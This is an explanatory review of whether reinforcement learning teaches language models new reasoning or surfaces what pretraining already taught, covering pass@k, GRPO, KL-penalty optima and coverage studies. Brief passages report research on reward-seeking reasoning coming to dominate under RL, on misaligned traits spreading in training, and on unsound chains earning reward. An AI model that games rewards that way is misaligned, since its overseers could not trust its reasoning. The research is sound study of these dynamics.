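# Whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning in language models or elicits what pretraining taught

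## What the question asks, and the training stages it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers turn one into a *reasoning model* by training it to write a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that lead to a final answer. Since late 2024 they have mainly used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the network produces answers and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. The best-known early models trained this way are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

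Language models' scores on mathematics and programming rise steeply under RL, and researchers disagree about why. Some think RL teaches a model new ways of reasoning. Others think the model learned them earlier, while learning to predict text, and RL makes it use them more reliably. If the earlier stages limit what a model can do after RL, a developer who wants a more capable model should work on the text it learns from, and testing a model before RL can show a good deal about what it could do afterward.

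### How developers make a reasoning model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. At each position the network predicts the next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. This favours whatever the text says, so a wrong solution on a web page counts as much as a right one. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the network behind R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as web pages and e-books with a substantial share of mathematics and code. The resulting network continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several such networks questions with no surrounding instructions. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Liu and colleagues suspect that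 Qwen's pretraining text already contained questions followed by their answers.

Mid-training keeps the same objective as pretraining but uses selected text, which often includes mathematics, code and worked solutions. The term *base model* covers the network after pretraining and any mid-training, so "the base model already knew it" doesn't specify which stage taught it. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model's accuracy was 0.1% before mid-training and 35.7% after it, with no RL. Part of the mid-training text consisted of synthetic reasoning traces, which are chains of thought that other models had generated.

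In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the network trains on prompts paired with chosen answers. It still learns to predict the next token, but now in answers it is meant to imitate. Those answers may come from people, from a stronger model (*distillation*), or from the network itself, with the wrong ones filtered out (*rejection fine-tuning*). DeepSeek's researchers skipped SFT for an experimental model named R1-Zero because they suspected that human solutions, which tend to leave out doubt and checking, would narrow what the network tried.

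In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer provides questions with known results and a program that checks the model's answers against them, but no answers to imitate. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem as an illustration: 834 students take music, and they make up two-thirds of the school; how many students attend it? Suppose the model writes sixteen answers. Four divide 834 by two-thirds and get 1,251, which is correct, and the other twelve are wrong, some because they multiply and get 556. The program checks the final number and gives the four a reward of 1 and the twelve a reward of 0. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, compares each answer with the others in its group, then makes the tokens of the four correct answers somewhat more probable and those of the twelve wrong ones somewhat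 less.

The program doesn't check the steps, so a faulty argument that happens to reach 1,251 earns the full reward. If all sixteen answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the network learns nothing from the question. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get an occasional right answer as a precondition for RL. But the network that writes the answers changes with every update. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 updates on 512 answers each, more than five million answers, and the network that wrote the last of them behaved very differently from the base model.

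### Success in one attempt and in many

Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, averaged over the problems of a test. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a network solves a given problem with probability p at each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

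*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows a programming problem that OpenAI's Codex model solved in 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, the chance of at least one correct solution is about 5% in ten independent attempts, 39% in a hundred, and more than 99% in a thousand. Codex solved 28.8% of the paper's 164 test problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

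In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives values that are too low on average, because the curve bends downwards. Chen and colleagues instead draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k of the n answers includes a correct one. This chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

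Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@k. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k, while one that solves each problem half of the time scores 50% with one attempt and 99.9% with ten. A rise in pass@1 therefore doesn't show whether the model's *coverage*, the set of problems it solves at least once in a given number of attempts, has grown.

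### The claim that reflection emerges

The dispute in its present form began in January 2025, when DeepSeek reported on R1-Zero. According to the revised report of January 2026, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL. Its answers also grew longer, and it went back over its steps and tried alternatives. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent, which DeepSeek presented as an "aha moment". *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) quotes the original report's claim that reflection and similar behaviours "emerge as a result of the model's interaction" with its RL environment.

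In the revised report, Guo and colleagues write that pretrained networks have substantial potential for complex reasoning. They add that DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining text included a good deal of written-out reasoning, so the model could produce plausible candidates for RL to select and improve. This is more guarded than the claim readers often attribute to them, that RL created reflection from nothing.

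In March 2025, Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 questions from the MATH training set. Even before any RL, its answers contained "Aha", "wait" and attempts to verify the problem. R1-Zero reflected in this way more often, but the answers in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate. A month later, *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* reported that models still in pretraining could also detect the mistake when given a flawed line of reasoning followed by "Wait,".

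Kou and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence on the word "wait", which they tracked through the training histories of open models. In 18 RL runs that started from base models in which the word was practically absent, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and only one trained model wrote "wait" more than once per 20,000 tokens. In Olmo-3, the word was rare after pretraining, reached about four occurrences per thousand tokens with mid-training, and then roughly tripled under RL. The original "aha" is therefore poor evidence that RL invents a habit of reflection. It is equally poor evidence for the opposite view, because the 18 runs gained most of their accuracy without the word, and the origin of a verbal habit does not establish where the ability to solve problems comes from.

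### The two positions

The *surfacing hypothesis* is the claim that RL and SFT mainly select behaviours that the base model already has. Its defenders use *sharpening* to mean shifting probability towards answers the model could already produce, and *latent capability* to mean an ability the model has but rarely shows. They point out that RLVR can reinforce only what the model itself has written, and that pretraining text is full of proofs, code and argument. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states a strong form of the hypothesis, in which light fine-tuning teaches a model to set out its existing reasoning as a chain of thought, and all later methods, including distillation, remain "ultimately bounded by what pretraining provides".

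In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) draw the boundary differently. They found that base models overtake their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts. They hold that current RLVR stays within the base model's abilities, but that distillation can bring in new patterns from the teacher. Their boundary seems easier to defend, since distillation trains the network on text from outside and RLVR does not.

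The opposing position is that RL can combine weak pieces into procedures that the base model did not have in usable form. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a network on symbol-rewriting puzzles, where they knew the whole pretraining distribution. After RL, it solved problems that the pretrained network rarely solved even with far more samples. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that in chess RL amplified correct moves the network already preferred on easy puzzles, and made correct moves that had been nearly absent more likely on hard ones. They compared the network after RL with the network after SFT, not with the base model.

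In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) support this position with a numerical example. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the network gets each one right 30% of the time, independently. It then solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If RL raises each step to 70%, it solves the problem 17% of the time. They concede that RL may add no new knowledge here, but they count the result as a new capability because the network almost never reached the full solution before. A defender of the surfacing hypothesis could accept the same numbers and call the improvement sharpening.

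The disagreement is partly about how terms are defined and partly about which tasks are tested. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning sharpened existing abilities on tasks that pretraining had covered well and extended what models could do on tasks just beyond that coverage. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question can't be answered without specifying what the base model can do on the task. Determining this requires a test, and researchers use at least four.

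### Four meanings of "already present"

The most permissive test requires only that the model give a correct solution *non-zero probability*. Practically every base model passes it on every problem, because the output layer gives every token in the vocabulary some positive probability, and so gives some to every finite text. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts k, even tokens picked uniformly at random would eventually spell out a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance of producing one particular 100-token solution this way is one in 10^500 per attempt. A sampling rule that cuts off unlikely tokens can make the probability exactly zero, even though the model itself assigns a positive one.

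A more useful test is whether the correct answer appears within a realistic number of samples, which Yue and colleagues take to be 128 or 1,024. The result depends on that number, the prompt and the sampling settings, so an answer that is absent under one set of conditions may appear under others. For example, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 128 attempts in more than a quarter of trials. A correct answer isn't conclusive either, because in mathematics a model can reach the right number by a bad argument, so someone has to read the solutions to check.

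Another question is whether a small intervention brings out the ability, which researchers call *elicitation*. Wang, Dravid and colleagues fixed the first two tokens of Olmo-3-7B's answers (a full stop with a blank line, then the word "Okay") without changing its weights. Pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with RL. Those two tokens could hardly teach the model mathematics. With a longer prompt, or fine-tuning on some examples, it is harder to tell whether the intervention revealed the skill or taught it.

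The fourth meaning is that *only the component skills* are present. The network can carry out each step when told which one to take, but does not put the steps together. The five-step chain of Wang, Li and colleagues is an example. They treat a success rate of 0.24% as incapability because, they say, 128 samples would show no success. By the formula above, 128 samples would include at least one correct answer 27% of the time, and 1,024 samples would 92% of the time. On the same problem, the network would therefore usually fail with the smaller of Yue and colleagues' two sampling budgets and usually pass with the larger.

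The surfacing hypothesis is true by definition if a base model counts as already having a reasoning ability whenever it gives the solution a non-zero probability, and no experiment could then count against it. If having the component skills is enough, opponents of the hypothesis have little left to dispute, since they also say that RL builds on those skills. Experiments are mostly useful for testing standards between these two, by measuring how many samples or how small an intervention the base model needs to produce the complete solution.

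An experiment by Qu shows that the tests can disagree about the same model. It uses two operations on five-digit strings: one moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applied in that order, they turn 41907 into 19074 and then 49074. Qu fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-1.7B on each operation separately, until it carried out either one with near-perfect accuracy. The model then attempted 150 problems that chained two to four operations, 64 times each, and none of the 9,600 attempts was correct. It therefore has the ability by the component test but not by sampling at k = 64. Its probability of solving the problems could still be non-zero because, as Qu notes, no finite number of samples can distinguish a tiny probability from zero.

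The small-intervention test is inconclusive for this model. When Qu added a single pass over 100 examples of chained operations, the model's pass@1 on the held-out problems rose from zero to 6.4%. The examples could have either drawn out a latent skill or taught a new one.

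## What theory says training on rewards can reach

RLVR learns from differences in reward between answers that the model has written, so its reach depends first on how often a correct answer turns up. GRPO gives every token of answer i the same weight, the *advantage*, which it computes from the rewards of the whole group:

advantage of i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

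A positive advantage raises the probability of an answer's tokens, and a negative one lowers it. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. A single correct answer among eight gets +2.65, while seven correct answers get +0.38 each.

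If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If the model solves a question once in a thousand attempts, only 1 − 0.999^8, or about 0.8%, of groups of eight contain a success, and the other 99.2% provide no signal. If it succeeded once in a million attempts, R1-Zero's run of more than five million answers would have produced about five successes, unless training on other questions had raised the rate.

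### The optimum under a penalty

Many RLVR algorithms also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model q, usually the model as it was when RL began. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/q(y)) over answers y drawn from the trained model π. For one question, training then aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖q),

where a larger β keeps π closer to q.

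At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve this total. The value of adding probability to answer y is its reward r(y) minus β log(π(y)/q(y)), apart from a constant, so this quantity must be equal for all answers. Solving for π gives

π(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With rewards of 0 and 1, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of exp(1/β).

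With β = 0.2, the factor is e^5, or about 148. A 2% chance of a correct answer (odds of 1 to 49) rises to about 75% (odds of 148 to 49). A one-in-a-million chance rises only to about 0.015%, and a chance of zero stays at zero.

An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero for any β, but the other limits depend on β. With β = 0.05, the optimum multiplies the odds by about 485 million, which turns the one-in-a-million chance into 99.8%. Some training recipes also periodically replace the reference with the current model. If β stayed at 0.2 and training reached the optimum before each replacement, three rounds would multiply the odds by 148³, and one in a million would become about 77%. The formula assumes that training takes account of the reward of every possible answer, but real training has only the answers it samples, and for very rare successes that is usually the tighter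 limit.

### The support argument

A model's *support* is the set of answers to which it gives a non-zero probability. The model never writes an answer outside its support, so no reward can reinforce that answer, and the formula above leaves the answer's probability at zero. By this argument, RLVR redistributes probability among answers the starting model could already give. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) examines how far this argument holds in real training.

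They acknowledge that the strict version excludes almost nothing, since a language model gives practically every finite answer a non-zero probability. They therefore call a question *accessible* if one sampled answer has more than some threshold probability ε of passing the check. In experiments they measure coverage with n sampled answers per question, which can detect only a fairly coarse threshold. After 8,192 failures in a row, one can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

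Wu and colleagues compared RL-trained models, question by question, with the models they were trained from. They tested the first five models below on mathematics and other tasks, with between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per question. They tested OLMo only on mathematics, with 256 attempts per question.

| Trained model | Solved before and after RL | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
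| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

All six models lost more questions than they gained. Some turnover would happen by chance even if RL had changed nothing, because a question with a success rate near 1/n may be counted as solved in one sampling run and not in the next. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL's 48 gains against 175 losses are much too lopsided for that. Phi4-Reason-Plus's 16 gains against 23 losses could be chance. Most of the starting points were also not base models as defined here. ProRL began from a small Qwen model that had already learned from R1's answers by distillation, so its figures show only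 what RL added after that step.

Wu and colleagues also computed the perplexity, under each model, of solutions written by R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability, and measuring it does not depend on lucky draws. On AIME 2024 questions that ProRL had lost, the perplexity of Sonnet 4's solutions rose from 1.70 to 2.12. On questions that ProRL had gained in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, their perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38.

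Wu and colleagues list one graph-colouring task as an expansion because the starting model solved nothing in a single attempt and ProRL solved 88%. With 4,096 attempts, however, the starting model reached 90% and ProRL 100%, so most of the improvement was on problems the starting model could already solve given enough attempts. A puzzle called boxnet is better evidence of new coverage. After 16,384 attempts the starting model had solved 35% and ProRL 49%, a slightly wider gap than at 4,096.

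Wu and colleagues offer two hypotheses for such gains. RL may make weak partial skills reliable enough to work together, so that small gains multiply across steps. It may also teach the model to write answers in the form the checking program accepts. ProRL's training included tasks from the same collection, and the starting model often gave answers in other formats. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the checker more tolerant before comparing the two models, which reduces the effect of formatting but may not remove it.

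### Why real training can lose solutions

The losses fit the penalty formula less well than the gains do. At the optimum, every correct answer to a question becomes more probable by the same factor, so the success rate can't fall. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k also can't fall for any k if one samples directly from the two distributions. The losses must therefore come from something the ideal calculation leaves out.

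Part of the measured loss could come from the sampling settings. Sampling used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and kept only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability at each step. If RL has made one continuation dominant, the 95% cutoff can exclude a rarer one that it would have kept before training. The answer could then still be present in the model's full distribution, even though these settings exclude it.

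The calculation also assumes that the probability of each answer to each question can change independently. A network computes all of them with the same weights, so an update on one question changes the answers to others. Suppose a model can solve counting problems by listing every case systematically. This method always works, but the model uses it in only 10% of its answers to easy questions and 0.1% of its answers to hard ones. Its usual shortcut works half the time on easy questions and never on hard ones. On easy questions, more than half of the groups of eight answers contain a systematic one, so RL can often reinforce the method. Suppose RL raises its use on easy questions to 60%, which multiplies the odds by 13.5. If the shared weights multiply the odds on hard questions by the same amount, the success rate there rises from 0.1% to 1.3%, and the share of groups with a success rises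 from 0.8% to about 10%, enough for RL to start learning from the hard questions directly.

Experiments have to determine how much of this transfer happens in a real network. The same mechanism can also make a model worse at harder questions. Reinforcing one method on easy questions makes other methods less likely, and one of those may have been the only way the model could solve some of the harder ones.

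Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and found that losses built up as training went on. On OlympiadBench, with 256 attempts per question, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 after 30 updates, and had gained 5 and lost 61 after 300. They also trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one mathematics dataset with either DAPO or SFT. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, DAPO gained 12 questions and lost 34, while SFT gained 28 and lost 18. So a net loss was not inevitable with that starting model and dataset. But SFT also gives the model written solutions to imitate, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the extra text.

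*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a toy mathematical model in which a rare pattern of reasoning, thinking about how to obtain reward, competes with behaviours that earn reward without such thinking. Even when the pattern's initial probability is very low, it can dominate after training if the RL tasks are diverse enough. When initial probability and task diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where the pattern dominates from those where it does not. The model is not evidence about trained networks, but it gives a case in which low initial probability does not determine the final result.

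### Sharpening and the cost of search

RLVR makes answers more probable if they pass an outside check. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) analyses training that replaces this check with the model's own confidence. It defines sharpening as any process that shifts the base model towards responses with a higher *self-reward*, a score of the model's confidence in a response.

A simple self-reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole response. Putting this into the penalty formula gives probabilities proportional to q(y)^(1 + 1/β). With β = 1, each probability is squared and then rescaled, so three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. Accuracy rises if the model's most probable answers tend to be its best ones, even though the reward adds no outside information.

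A model can need training to give the answer to which it already assigns the highest probability, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely ways to continue, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.06. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that answer has a probability of 0.36. Choosing the most likely token at each step leads to A and misses the most likely answer. Long answers have so many possible continuations that finding the best one takes a lot of computation. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* describes this as hidden knowledge, meaning that the model's self-reward correlates with quality but high-scoring responses are hard to generate. Self-training does the search during training, so that the model later produces such responses directly.

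This definition is narrower than the usual one in the dispute over RL, where sharpening covers any shift towards answers the model could already produce. The difference matters when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Suppose that, in the earlier problem about music students, the most probable answer is 556 and the correct one, 1,251, comes second. Sharpening in the formal sense would make 556 more frequent, while RLVR would favour 1,251. RLVR can therefore change which answer is most probable, which formal sharpening cannot do, although a defender of the surfacing hypothesis could still say that the model was able to produce both answers before RL.

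RLVR concentrates a model's final answers. Wu and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly spread. On five mathematics tests, ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The entropy of its individual token choices rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.52. On average, the model varied its wording or its steps more but reached the same answer more often.

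The rarer good answers are at the start, the more draws it takes to find one. If a fraction c of a model's answers are correct, a learner that draws answers and keeps the ones that pass needs 1/c draws on average for each success. That is 50 draws at 2% and a million draws at one in a million. Theorists express this with a *coverage coefficient*, the ratio of good answers' probability under the target model to their probability under the starting model. (This is different from coverage as a set of solved problems.) If the target model gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the starting model, the ratio is 1/c.

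*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) analyzes how the base model affects the computation needed for exploration. Its error bounds contain a coefficient that grows as good answers become rarer under the base model relative to the target. One bound adds a penalty when M, a setting that governs how much the algorithm samples, is less than 16 times the square of this coefficient. If good answers become ten times rarer, the smallest M that avoids the penalty becomes a hundred times larger. This bound gives an amount of sampling that is sufficient for one algorithm.

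The figure of 1/c draws, by contrast, applies to any search for a first success that samples from a fixed model and checks the results. No choice of reward or update rule can shorten that search, because neither has any effect before the first success. The learner needs samples from a different distribution. RL changes the distribution gradually when success on other questions updates the model, and a developer can change it immediately by supplying hints or a stronger model's solutions.

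### Following a trait through training

The same reasoning applies to habits that aren't explicitly rewarded. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for explaining why some traits of a model become more common during RL. TSD quantifies the training pressures behind such a change, so researchers can test claims they have so far mostly argued in words. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed it with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, mainly to find out which pressures make misaligned traits more common. They report verifying it across RL pipelines.

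A separate paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. When an update only reweights a fixed set of answers, the equation is

change in the trait's frequency = covariance of w and z / average of w,

where z is 1 for an answer that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and w is the factor by which the update multiplies the answer's probability before rescaling.

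Suppose 20% of a model's answers include a check of the result, and that half of the answers with a check are correct, compared with 10% of those without. If an update doubles the weight of correct answers, the average of w is 1.18 and its covariance with checking is 0.064. Dividing the covariance by the average shows that checking becomes more common by 5.4 percentage points, although the reward depends only on the final answer. A habit can spread because it occurs alongside correct answers, whether or not it helps to produce them.

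*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tests the equation over repeated GRPO updates on small language models. The reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, and the experiments added a trait that was correlated with this quality but absent from the reward function. They varied the strength of the correlation and the trait's initial frequency. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with the reward and rarer when they correlated negatively. A trait that appeared in none of the available answers could not change in frequency, however strong its assumed link with reward, because its covariance with w is zero.

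This resembles the support argument, and the same qualification applies. That experiment used a fixed set of answers, while a language model in open-ended training writes new ones after every update. Each update is calculated from the current model's answers, so a habit missing from the base model's samples can still spread if changes to the shared weights first cause it to appear.

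## Comparing base and trained models by repeated sampling

In theory, RL can widen or narrow a model's coverage. To measure which happens, researchers usually give a base model and its RL-trained version the same problems, sample many answers from each, and plot pass@k against k. The trained model normally scores higher at k = 1. If the base model overtakes it at larger k, the base model solves more of the problems at least once, even though a single attempt is less likely to succeed on average.

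Two problems are enough to produce such a crossing. Suppose the base model solves each problem in 2% of its attempts. After RL, the model solves one of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The curves cross between 34 and 35 attempts. Anyone who needs the first answer to be right would choose the trained model. The curves cross because the model could solve the second problem before RL but can't solve it afterward. With more problems, the curves can cross more than once, and *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a bound on the number of crossings.

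### The curves for mathematics, code and images

Yue and colleagues made this comparison across many models. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained with GRPO on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which were known for strong AIME results.

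Both models in each pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The temperature was 0.6 and top-p was 0.95, as in Wu and colleagues' tests. The researchers drew 128 answers per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on the small competition sets AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

With few attempts per problem, the trained models were ahead on every test. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem, or roughly 24 of the 272 problems. On AIME 2024, the RL-trained models started nearly 30 points ahead but lost that lead as the number of attempts increased.

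The code and image experiments showed the same pattern, but they did not start from base models. One coding model was an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B trained further on 12,000 programming problems. Another, DeepCoder-14B, was built from a model trained on R1's answers. For images, Yue and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems and tested it on two sets of visual mathematics questions, with the multiple-choice questions removed.

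Results on individual problems show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including 19 that the starting model had also solved. On Minerva, RL increased the number of problems the model solved nearly every time and reduced the number it solved in 10% or 20% of attempts, but it also increased the number it never solved.

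Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random, had both models write 16 answers to each, and computed the perplexity of all the answers under the base model. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the base model tends to write text like them. The researchers conclude from this that the trained model's reasoning paths already lie within the base model's distribution.

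Two problems are a narrow basis for that conclusion. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, which can hide a single rare step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. That token raises the solution's perplexity by less than 1%, but the base model would take the step only once in 10,000 attempts.

### Other algorithms, longer training and distillation

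To check whether GRPO was simply poor at preserving coverage, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
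| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

The choice of algorithm made little difference. All six algorithms at least doubled pass@1 but left it more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 on Omni-MATH. At k = 256, every trained model is ahead of the base model on MATH-500, and three of the six are ahead on Omni-MATH. The margins are tiny (0.6 points on Omni-MATH is about five problems), so coverage seems to have barely changed.

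The GRPO figures come from a model after 150 updates, and the loss of coverage appeared with further training. Between updates 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the Omni-MATH test problems, where pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k at large k, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although one might expect the penalty to protect coverage.

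DeepSeek had distilled R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-7B by fine-tuning it on reasoning written by R1, and the resulting model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's throughout. Yue and colleagues cite this result to claim that distillation, unlike RLVR, can widen coverage. The result is little evidence either way on whether RL can create new reasoning patterns, because R1 had itself learned through RL, starting from a different and much larger base model.

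### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would get the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64% of problems, so a high pass@1,024 need not reflect reasoning. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the base model Qwen2.5-32B is asked about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. It assumes without justification that the rhombus is a square and still arrives at the correct answer, 480.

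Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K, which is calculated like pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1 to check each chain three times. They report separate results for chains that passed at least one check, at least two, and all three.

Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-32B by ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. Its lead was clearer on AIME 2025, whose questions were released after the base model's training data cutoff. The models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, since the base model could already solve those problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. RL brought no improvement on Minerva, possibly because that test includes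 physics and free-form answers, while DAPO's training problems all had whole-number answers.

Mistakes by the judge could affect the two models unequally. If it wrongly rejected 30% of sound chains, a base model with one sound chain for a problem would lose credit 30% of the time, while a trained model with a hundred would almost never lose it. Counting chains that passed any of the three checks reduces this bias, but the judge may make the same mistake each time. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand.

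Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions themselves. On GSM8K, they checked the problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the model could sometimes guess the answer without reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems that each model solved, they found a valid chain for 5 of the base model's 6, excluding one unclear case, and 4 of the trained model's 6.

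These checks show that many of the base model's rare successes are more than luck, but they cover few AIME problems, and their results depend on how strictly the reader judges the reasoning. Yue and colleagues print as correct one solution to an AIME problem about residents who own several kinds of item. In it, the model miscalculates one sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905. Both sums are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and it gets the right answer, 73. The method is sound, but a judge told to look for calculation errors, as Wen's was, should reject the solution.

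Lucky guesses may explain much of the crossing on AIME, but they don't explain the crossing in general. The better evidence for this comes from programming, where the starting models also overtook the trained ones, even though a program has to pass a whole set of tests, which is nearly impossible by guessing.

Wen and colleagues also argue that RLVR favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose 20% of a model's chains of thought are sound, and sound chains reach the correct answer 90% of the time, compared with 10% for unsound ones. In a large group of answers, GRPO gives sound chains an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. However, any chain that reaches the correct answer gets +1.69, even if it is unsound. The argument assumes that sound chains are more likely to lead to correct answers, and it is unconvincing if the model reaches its answers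 without using what it writes.

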